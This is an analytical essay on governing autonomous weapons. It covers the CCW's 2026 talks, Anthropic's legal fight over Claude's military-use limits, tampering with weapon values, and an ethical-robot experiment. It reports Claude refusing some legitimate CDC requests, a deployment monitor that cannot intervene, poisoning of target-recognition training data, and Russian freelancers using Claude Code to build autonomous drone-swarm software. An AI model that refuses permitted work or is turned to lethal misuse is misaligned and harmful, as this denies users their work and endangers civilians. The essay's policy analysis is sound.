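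Governments have also signed declarations on military AI, which are easier to agree on than treaties largely because they are not legally binding. The United States launched one in 2023 on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and more than 50 states endorsed it. About 60 endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul in 2024, though China did not.

### What the experts agreed

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to write the elements of an "instrument", which could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

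The report gives the parties their first shared working definition, which depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what it was designed for. On the day of adoption, In den Bosch explained that a weapon falls outside the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen a specific target or group of targets, according to a UN transcript. Norway's delegate had given examples earlier that week, recorded in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A vehicle with a particular licence plate is a specific target and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, but "enemy vehicles" is neither.

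This is close to the American line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also means the same drone can meet the definition on one mission and not on the next. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore think tank, cites the American LUCAS drone as proof that the problem is no longer theoretical. LUCAS flies itself to a target and explodes on impact, and the US military used it against Iran in February 2026. But if a person picked each target, those attacks didn't meet the definition.

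The report also requires control and human judgment over these weapons, so that their use complies with the law of armed conflict. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy's delegate said people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Türkiye had already stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control. Other provisions call for measures to reduce bias and to ensure people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The ICRC welcomed the statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

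Delegates disagreed about how much the report would prohibit. France praised its "clear prohibitions", while Brazil said the final version had diluted them. In the ICRC's view, the report mostly recalls existing law instead of giving practical guidance to the people who build and use the weapons. That seems right, judging by the several provisions that drafters removed from the December 2025 draft (the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text*, 2025) and its successors.

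| Provision in earlier drafts | What it could have meant in practice |
|---|---|
| Attack only things that are military by nature | A drone could attack a tank, but not a bus that soldiers had borrowed |
| Do not use weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit | No launching a drone without a good idea of what it might hit |
| Do not make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully | No exporting a drone that can't tell soldiers from civilians |
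| Ensure reliability, predictability and traceability | Investigators could find out why a drone attacked a school |
| Have a human authorise material changes to missions and targets | A drone could not add tractors to its own target list |
| Repeat the legal review after modifications | A retrained recogniser would go back to the lawyers |

According to the UN transcript, in den Bosch explained on September 3 that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, in the provision on making and transferring weapons, and that "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He therefore deleted the provision. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted the text. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

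### The moral choices it leaves open

The agreed text settles a few points. Any use of autonomous weapons must comply with the law of armed conflict, so users may not aim them at civilians. People must exercise some control over the weapons and answer for the results. A government that accepted the text can't consistently excuse an unlawful attack by blaming the weapon.

But every framework that might govern the drone over the village could fit within these limits, except perhaps the strictest versions of the dignity objection. The report does not specify how many civilian deaths are excessive, how sure a weapon must be of its target, how long it must wait for civilians to leave, or whether reluctant conscripts deserve more care than volunteers. Ireland's delegate was disappointed that the final text dropped a reference to the role of ethical perspectives.

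It also does not specify whether autonomous weapons may target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or have a target profile that represents a person. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces would use them. The ICRC was still asking for this ban at the end of the September meeting.

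Its second proposal was to restore the limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank will almost certainly still be a military target when the weapon reaches it, whereas a civilian bus carrying soldiers may have gone back to carrying civilians. In the village, the drone could attack an army ammunition carrier, but not a farmer's truck that the army had borrowed for the day. Neither proposal would protect the guards or the six civilians if the truck was a permitted target.

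### Hacking, theft and later changes

One of the eleven guiding principles that the CCW's parties adopted in 2019 is that states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider physical security, cybersecurity against hacking and false data, and the risk of terrorists obtaining them. Another is that risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment. Both are sensible, but a state could arguably comply with the first by considering the risk of hacking and then doing nothing about it.

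The 2026 report seems to add little detail to the 2019 principles on changes after deployment, although India's delegate said that it builds on them and makes them more concrete. When delegations reviewed the report in September, France listed legal reviews of modified weapons, and limits on a weapon's ability to modify its own mission, among the subjects still missing. Norway regretted the absence of the rule that a human must authorise material changes. Nobody in that debate raised hacking. Armenia had asked the group to address the risk of weapons being diverted after a sale, and noted that the revised draft did not do so.

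These omissions matter because the report's main safeguard, human judgment, may come long before the attack. If an officer raises a drone's limit on civilian deaths after lawyers have approved it, the report has no specific rule requiring the lawyers to review it again.

The missing rule on human authorisation would have helped only a little here, because the officer is human. It would stop a machine from changing its own targets, but a rule to stop a rogue officer or a political faction must specify which human may authorise the change. The draft's requirement for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", which Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep, comes closer to doing this.

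The US delegate said that the group needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. But American policy already requires such reviews, so the US presumably objects to an international rule. Türkiye said that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, and compliance would be harder to check if states withheld them.

### What governments wanted in November

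The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which had to decide what to do with it. Russia thought existing law was enough. Its delegate had said in September that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Israel also opposed a quick move to binding rules, and Türkiye had said the group's work should not lead to any binding instrument.

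China's position was less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, which committed it to very little. It had been more specific about the definition. Some delegations wanted to exclude a weapon from it only if a person had also determined the moment of engagement. China objected that this wording would include many weapons that are not autonomous, because the operators of passively triggered weapons, which have existed since the First World War, cannot know that moment in advance.

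Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Algeria, speaking for the African parties, and Brazil, speaking for 47 states, had also called for negotiations based on the report. Panama doubted that more discussion was worth the cost, and suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if the old mandate continued.

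The other European states were less united. Norway wanted negotiations but was willing to include non-binding guidelines. France could accept a negotiating mandate but offered to work on any mandate that might win consensus. Germany called the September report "an excellent result" and wanted to deepen the work. Britain stressed the need for broad support.

The ICRC wanted negotiations to begin at once. Its delegate stressed at the September meeting that the experts' old mandate was finished.

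The Review Conference ended on November 21 after an all-night session. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries had backed binding rules on a short timetable. They did not get them, and the expert group will instead meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The parties will decide between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the group has finished drafting.

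Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributes the failure to Russia, while Jurist blames opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States. Responsibility is difficult to assign under a consensus rule, because once one state has objected, the others have less need to. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

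The new mandate is some progress, because the group must now draft an instrument and not only its elements. But the group must do so by consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

### Would common rules settle whose ethics?

The case for common rules is that both sides in most wars would have accepted them, so a weapon that followed them would not be following only its owner's ethics. The argument is good as far as it goes. Its weakness is in what every state will accept. Suppose the parties tried to agree on the most civilians an autonomous weapon may endanger in one attack. One state would accept a limit of 0, another would insist on at least 5, and a third on at least 20. Each vetoes anything stricter than it can live with, so the strictest limit that can pass is:

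common limit = max(0, 5, 20) = 20

When a legislature, a government and a commander can each lower a weapon's limit, the lowest limit applies. Consensus among states has the opposite effect, because any state can block a new restriction. Panama's veto is formally equal to Russia's, but without agreement there is no new rule, which suits states that want to keep their weapons unrestricted. Russia also has the same veto over the rules as Ukraine, the country it invaded.

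The September report fits this objection well. Most of the provisions that went beyond existing law disappeared, and Türkiye could accept even the word "must" only because it read every "must" as describing an obligation that states already had.

Powerful states do sometimes give up a weapon they could have had. The best example is the protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted by consensus in 1995, although the United States had been developing such weapons. But armies could manage without blinding lasers. They are much less likely to give up a drone that can complete its attack when the enemy jams the radio link.

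States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could act there without Russia's consent. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building them stayed out. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also opposed moving the talks.

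Singapore is probably right about effectiveness in the short run. But a treaty among willing states would bind their forces and could stop their companies from selling the weapons to others. It could also restore the limits that states dropped to reach consensus, and add a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people.

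## A developer's limits against a government's demand for any lawful use

While diplomats argued about a treaty, the American company Anthropic tried to limit autonomous weapons by contract. It would not let the US military use its language model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare". The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, and punished Anthropic for refusing. By the end of September 2026, one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the government.

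### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. An officer who read Claude's analysis and then chose a target himself would apparently not have broken either rule.

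In autumn 2025 the department planned to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Hegseth made this demand general policy on January 9, 2026, with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's AI services contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's main reason for the limit on weapons was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the department that these proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing its military expertise. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

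The department can test whether Claude is reliable, so an objection based on unreliability lapses when a later model passes. An objection based on values might never lapse, but it supports only a right to refuse. Anthropic mostly claimed no more than that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces. This is a strong argument against letting a company approve individual attacks, but a much weaker one against a company that declines to supply its product for one use, especially since Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

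A demand for "any lawful use" leaves the government to make the hard choices, such as how many civilian deaths are excessive. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the department can rewrite, so a supplier that accepts this demand also accepts whatever lawful limits the department later chooses.

### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats don't fit together well, because the designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use,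 while using the Act would imply that the military can't do without it.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban on contractors. The war on Iran began on February 28, while Claude was reportedly still running inside the Maven targeting system.

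The department formalized the designation on March 3 under two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | The department's national security systems | Information technology across the federal government |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
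| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, September 25, by two votes to one |

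Negotiations continued. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment two days earlier, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Who could control the model

Michael warned in a four-page assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. He called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

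He had two incidents in mind. In the first, according to Michael, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. In the second, an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. If the first account is accurate, the department was right to object, since a commander under fire can't wait for a company's permission. The second incident is less worrying, because Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The district court could not tell whether the executive was worried about reliability, morality or the law.

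Anthropic had the opposite problem, because it could not control Claude at all after handing it over. The government did not dispute the following facts:

- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it.
- It cannot see what the department asks Claude to do. Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.
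- It cannot patch a deployed model. It has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before the department approves it.
- Its usage policy for the department is only a contract, with no technical means of enforcement.

If an officer connected Claude Gov to an armed drone and told it to choose its own targets, Anthropic would have no direct way to find out. If it learned of the breach, perhaps from a news report, it could complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but none of these would stop the drone.

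The department offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. In court it relied instead on the fear that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model before delivering it. This fear is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But it isn't a reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Signing the contract would not have removed the risk either, because the department's filing said that the risk existed regardless of its contractual rights.

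The government also did not always act as if it feared sabotage. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. That would be strange to permit if Claude might sabotage the system, because it could hide flaws in the software. News outlets also reported in April that the National Security Agency was beginning to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

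### The August judgment for Anthropic

Judge Lin suspended the orders in March. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. In August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The main exception was a claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president.

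She had three main grounds. First, she read § 3252 as a law against hidden attacks by an adversary, so it did not cover a supplier that openly, even stubbornly, insists on a contract term. Second, the department gave Anthropic no notice or chance to reply, although Anthropic could easily have explained that it had no access to deployed models. Third, the department did not explain why milder measures, such as ending its use of Claude in the ordinary way, would not have been enough.

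The third ground was free speech. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Direct evidence came from Michael's assessment, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

The judgment did not make the department accept Anthropic's limits. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and her March order did not require it to use Claude. Anthropic had won protection from punishment for refusing, which matters a lot to a company but does not restrict what the military's weapons do.

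### The September judgment for the government

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the exclusion under § 4713. The court had already declined to suspend the exclusion in April. In that ruling, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department reaffirmed its decision on June 3.

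Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supply chain risk under this statute need not involve bad motives. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes how they got there. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. What mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

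The majority's view of the facts relied heavily on how Claude is trained. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles and builds in some restrictions, such as a refusal to help make biological weapons. Katsas wrote that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

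If a buyer ignores a restriction in a contract, the model will still do what the buyer wants, but a model trained to follow the restriction may refuse, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Whatever the supplier's motives, an army has good reason to want to know about every such refusal before it depends on the model.

In the known example of a refusal, from 2025, Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The district court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. The incident shows that trained restrictions can obstruct legitimate government work, but not that Claude Gov would refuse a lawful military task. The department could test Claude Gov to find out.

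Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. In the passages CCIA quotes, she reads the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

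The wording partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests Congress had similar acts in mind. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words indicated that it meant to address different threats.

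The majority's reading could affect other suppliers of military AI. Suppose a company sells a model for drones and openly trains it never to fire on people. The department could always decline to buy it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the government needed to do only that about Claude. After the September ruling, the department could probably also bar the company from working for other military contractors, because its model "denies" a function the department wants. The secretary would still have to determine that this was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

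### Do the rulings conflict?

The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Judge Lin's need not conflict on the law, because the statutes differ, but they do conflict on motive. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the cause. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute became public, so she concluded that the publicity was the cause.

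The final refusal and the public quarrel happened at almost the same moment, so both accounts of the timing are accurate, and timing is no help in choosing between them. The breadth of the government's response is better evidence. A refusal to accept a contract term could explain why the department stopped buying Claude and kept it out of its contractors' work on military systems, but not why Hegseth tried to stop those contractors from buying anything from Anthropic for any purpose. Judge Lin considered that order, but the court in Washington was reviewing a different action, so each court may have been roughly right about the measure it was judging.

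On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. This is fairly weak evidence, because full appeals courts grant few such petitions and we would also need to know how many similar rulings the court left alone.

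### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department just as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published parts of it on February 28. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's because Directive 3000.09 does not always require a person to approve each attack.

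OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text cites the directive by its January 2023 date, but it also uses the phrase "applicable law", which would normally include later laws, so a court might not agree that all later changes are excluded. Even if they are, the contract preserves the 2023 policy, which permits autonomous weapons.

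The technical safeguards are stronger. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, it would operate its own safety software, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. A drone that depends on a distant data centre loses its model when the enemy jams the link, so the cloud-only limit is a real obstacle to the kind of autonomy armies want most. The limit would not stop a drone with a working link from taking orders from a model in the cloud.

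Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to a news site and that the district court quotes. He was criticising a rival on the day Anthropic lost the customer, so the memo is not independent evidence. The comparison is still awkward for the department, because a supplier that runs its own safety software in the cloud could probably change or interrupt the service during an operation. Michael feared Anthropic would do this, but Claude Gov did not give Anthropic that power.

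### Contracts, training and procurement

A contract is the most open way to limit a weapon, because both sides can read the rule, argue about it and change it without retraining a model. But it works only if the supplier can detect a breach and respond to it, and Anthropic had little ability to do either with Claude Gov.

A limit trained into the model can work even if the developer never learns what the customer is doing. But the customer and the developer may not know exactly what the limit is. A model trained to balance broad principles could refuse to help with a lawful attack that the developer would have allowed, or help with one that the developer would have forbidden.

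Procurement gives the buyer most of the power, because a supplier's refusal restrains the military only if every other capable supplier refuses too. If n suppliers each refuse with probability p, and they decide independently:

chance that all refuse = pⁿ

If four suppliers decide independently and each is 50 percent likely to refuse, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If punishing one company makes the others less willing to refuse, and each supplier's likelihood of refusing falls to 30 percent, the chance drops to 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. In practice, companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a shared industry standard could make a joint refusal more likely. But Hegseth said the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

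Congress could set limits that apply whichever company supplies the AI. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills and would restrict AI surveillance of Americans. If a bill like this became law, "any lawful use" would exclude uses that broke its limits, and the department could not avoid those limits by switching suppliers.

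Congress would also have to check that the department obeyed. Section 3252 already requires the secretary to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters Hegseth sent them about Anthropic did not include that explanation.

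## Which changes to a weapon's values count as tampering

Agreeing on a weapon's limits achieves little if somebody can quietly change them later. But armies change their weapons constantly, mostly for good reasons, so a definition of tampering has to allow ordinary updates.

A change to a weapon's values is tampering if whoever caused it had no right to make it, or made it outside the agreed procedure. A legitimate change therefore has to pass both tests:

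legitimate change = right to make it AND agreed procedure

Suppose a general has the authority to raise a drone's limit on civilian deaths from 5 to 20. If he phones a friendly technician to make the change instead of issuing the order properly, he has tampered with the drone. A technician who has a valid password and raises the limit on his own initiative has also tampered with it.

Neither test measures whether the new values are better, so a lawful change can still be terrible. An engineer who secretly lowers the limit from 20 to 5 may save lives, but she is still tampering, and the next person to use the same route may want a limit of 50.

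### Updates, faults and tricks

Several other events can make a weapon attack the wrong thing.

| What happens | Do the values change? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanic replaces a broken camera with an identical one | No | Maintenance |
| The government raises the limit from 5 to 20 by the agreed procedure | Yes | Policy change |
| A fault flips one bit of memory and turns a limit of 5 into 37 | Yes, but nobody changed them | Malfunction |
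| The enemy disguises a bus as a troop carrier | No | Deception |
| A contractor raises the limit to 20 without approval | Yes | Tampering |

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Locking the software doesn't stop a disguised bus from fooling the weapon. Better cameras might, but they don't protect against a corrupt contractor.

Maintenance is the hardest to separate from a change of values. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a Russian effort, begun in 2025, to collect drone video, operators' telemetry and strike results, partly to create labelled data for training AI models. A target-recognition model trained on such records learns from what pilots attacked. If pilots hit ambulances and logged the strikes as successes, the next version might treat ambulances as targets, although nobody had ordered it to. That would be a terrible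 update, but it would not be tampering if the engineers had the authority to retrain the model and followed the procedure. The fault would lie in the procedure, for failing to check how the new version treats ambulances.

An enemy who knew about this kind of training could stage hundreds of false scenes for the cameras and mistrain every later drone, whereas disguising one bus fools only one drone. The owner's engineers would then install the corrupted model with all the right approvals. This should still count as tampering, because the enemy caused the change and had no right to. The tests therefore have to consider who caused a change as well as who installed it.

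The definition also covers an engineer at the front who skips the required tests to deploy a fix for new jamming the same night. She means no harm, but an inspector who finds an unapproved file in a weapon can't tell why it was put there, and if harmless shortcuts are common, a harmful one will not stand out. A fast emergency procedure would be a better way to handle urgent fixes, with changes that expire after a few days unless somebody confirms them.

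Stealing a weapon's software does not change the weapon, so theft alone isn't tampering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, apparently spying for the Russian state, who stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. They learned how the product was built and who supplied its parts. This knowledge could help someone fool the drone's camera or alter its software later.

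### Commanders and heads of government

A commander who raises a casualty limit without the authority to do so is tampering. The Israeli order of October 2023, which raised the limit to 20, was a policy change if the people who issued it had that authority. It would have been tampering if a legislature had capped the limit at 10.

The law of armed conflict also limits what orders people can give. Nobody has the authority to order a weapon to attack marked ambulances carrying the wounded, so a change that makes it do so is tampering, no matter how senior the officer who signs it. This test is less helpful for a limit of 20 civilian deaths, because people disagree about how many deaths are excessive, and so would disagree about whether the order was tampering. Requiring somebody else's approval above a fixed number is cruder, but an engineer can at least tell when an order exceeds that number.

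A harder case is a head of government who wants to use the army's drones against protesters. He appoints loyal engineers, who retrain the recogniser on pictures of demonstrations and redraw the map so that the drones may fly over the capital. The engineers have valid passwords and complete every form, so their changes follow procedure, but they have no right to make them if the constitution forbids using the armed forces this way.

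Somebody outside the chain of command has to say so. If the leader has packed the courts or persuaded parliament to legalise the operation, the change may pass both tests. The American presidential memorandum of June 2026 does not help either, because the government itself wants the change.

Developers can easily remove a legal check from software when the customer doesn't want it, as a surveillance system in Mali shows. Anthropic found that someone, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a platform for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records, but the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. No outsider broke in, and the intelligence service was presumably content with the result. Although surveillance software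 is not a weapon, an army could remove a drone's rule against attacking civilians in the same way.

### Sellers, captors and copiers

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper Bild that a "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but nobody produced evidence of one. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one existed, and Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

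The United States can weaken another country's F-35s without altering them, because the aircraft depend on American spare parts, software updates and mission data, including the catalogue of radar signals that helps them recognise enemy equipment. Withholding updates is therefore not tampering, although a fighter with an old catalogue may not survive against new air defences. Secretly altering an update so that the aircraft no longer treats a friend of the seller as hostile would be tampering, because a buyer who agrees to receive updates has not agreed to that. If the contract stated the restriction, it would be a condition of sale.

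An F-35's pilot might notice that something was wrong, but an exported autonomous drone has no pilot, so a hidden restriction could go unnoticed until the drone failed to fire. Control by the seller can do good, for instance by stopping a buyer from turning the drones on its own citizens. But the same control lets the seller abandon a democracy that is being invaded, and the seller doesn't answer to the people who would suffer in either case.

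The right to change a weapon can pass to a new owner. Under the law of armed conflict, a state that captures enemy military equipment on the battlefield normally becomes its owner. If it reprograms a captured drone by its own procedures and removes the enemy's markings, it has arguably acquired a new weapon, which it must review and use lawfully like any other. Slipping the altered drone back into the enemy's fleet, however, would plainly be tampering. Even when the captor has the right to change the drone, the original owner will want it to erase itself on capture, so tamper resistance is useful against legitimate changes too.

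An enemy can sometimes read the software in a captured weapon. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), a Russian drone with experimental AI targeting exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 and killed three people. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia module in the wreckage with the recognition software unencrypted. Ukrainians can learn from that code what the drone looks for, which helps them hide from it. Reusing such a drone would require more, including an intact airframe and a way to load new software.

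Copying someone else's AI is different again. *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones* (Tucker, Defense One, 2026) reported that American companies were raising the alarm about such copying. *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (The Insider, 2026) describes the best-documented case, in which a small group of Russian freelancers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for a swarm of exploding drones. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. The model could choose targets, including a class called "person", and detonate the drone without human involvement. The group trained a separate recogniser on captured battlefield footage to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy", with Russian equipment on the friendly list.

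The freelancers said they had money from the Russian Defence Ministry and a state research fund, a claim Anthropic could not confirm. They had broken Anthropic's rules, and it blocked their accounts. This was misuse of a model rather than tampering with a weapon, because the freelancers had not altered Claude and the drones had the values their makers wanted.

Anthropic could block the accounts because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't do this. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia adapts models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use instead of training large models from scratch. Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use, with exceptions for the United States and some of its allies, but Meta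 can't enforce the licence on a copy in Moscow. Fine-tuning that copy may remove restrictions Meta wanted, but it doesn't alter anyone else's weapon, so better security on American or European drones wouldn't prevent it.

### How one line of code reversed a robot

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by altering a single line of code.

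Vanderelst and Winfield based the experiment on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a player bets on which cup it is under. Two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, stood in an arena with two marked positions that served as buttons, one right and one wrong. A red robot played a human who did not know which button was right. A blue robot knew the answer and carried what they call an ethical layer, which ran about once a second.

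1. It inferred from the red robot's direction which button the red robot was heading for.
2. It listed five possible actions for the blue robot: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button.
3. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the red robot would go wherever the blue one pointed.
4. It scored the results and carried out the best action, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

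Each robot's score depended on d, its final distance from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one standing a metre from the button scores almost 1. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that determined whose score counted.

| Version | Score used | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|
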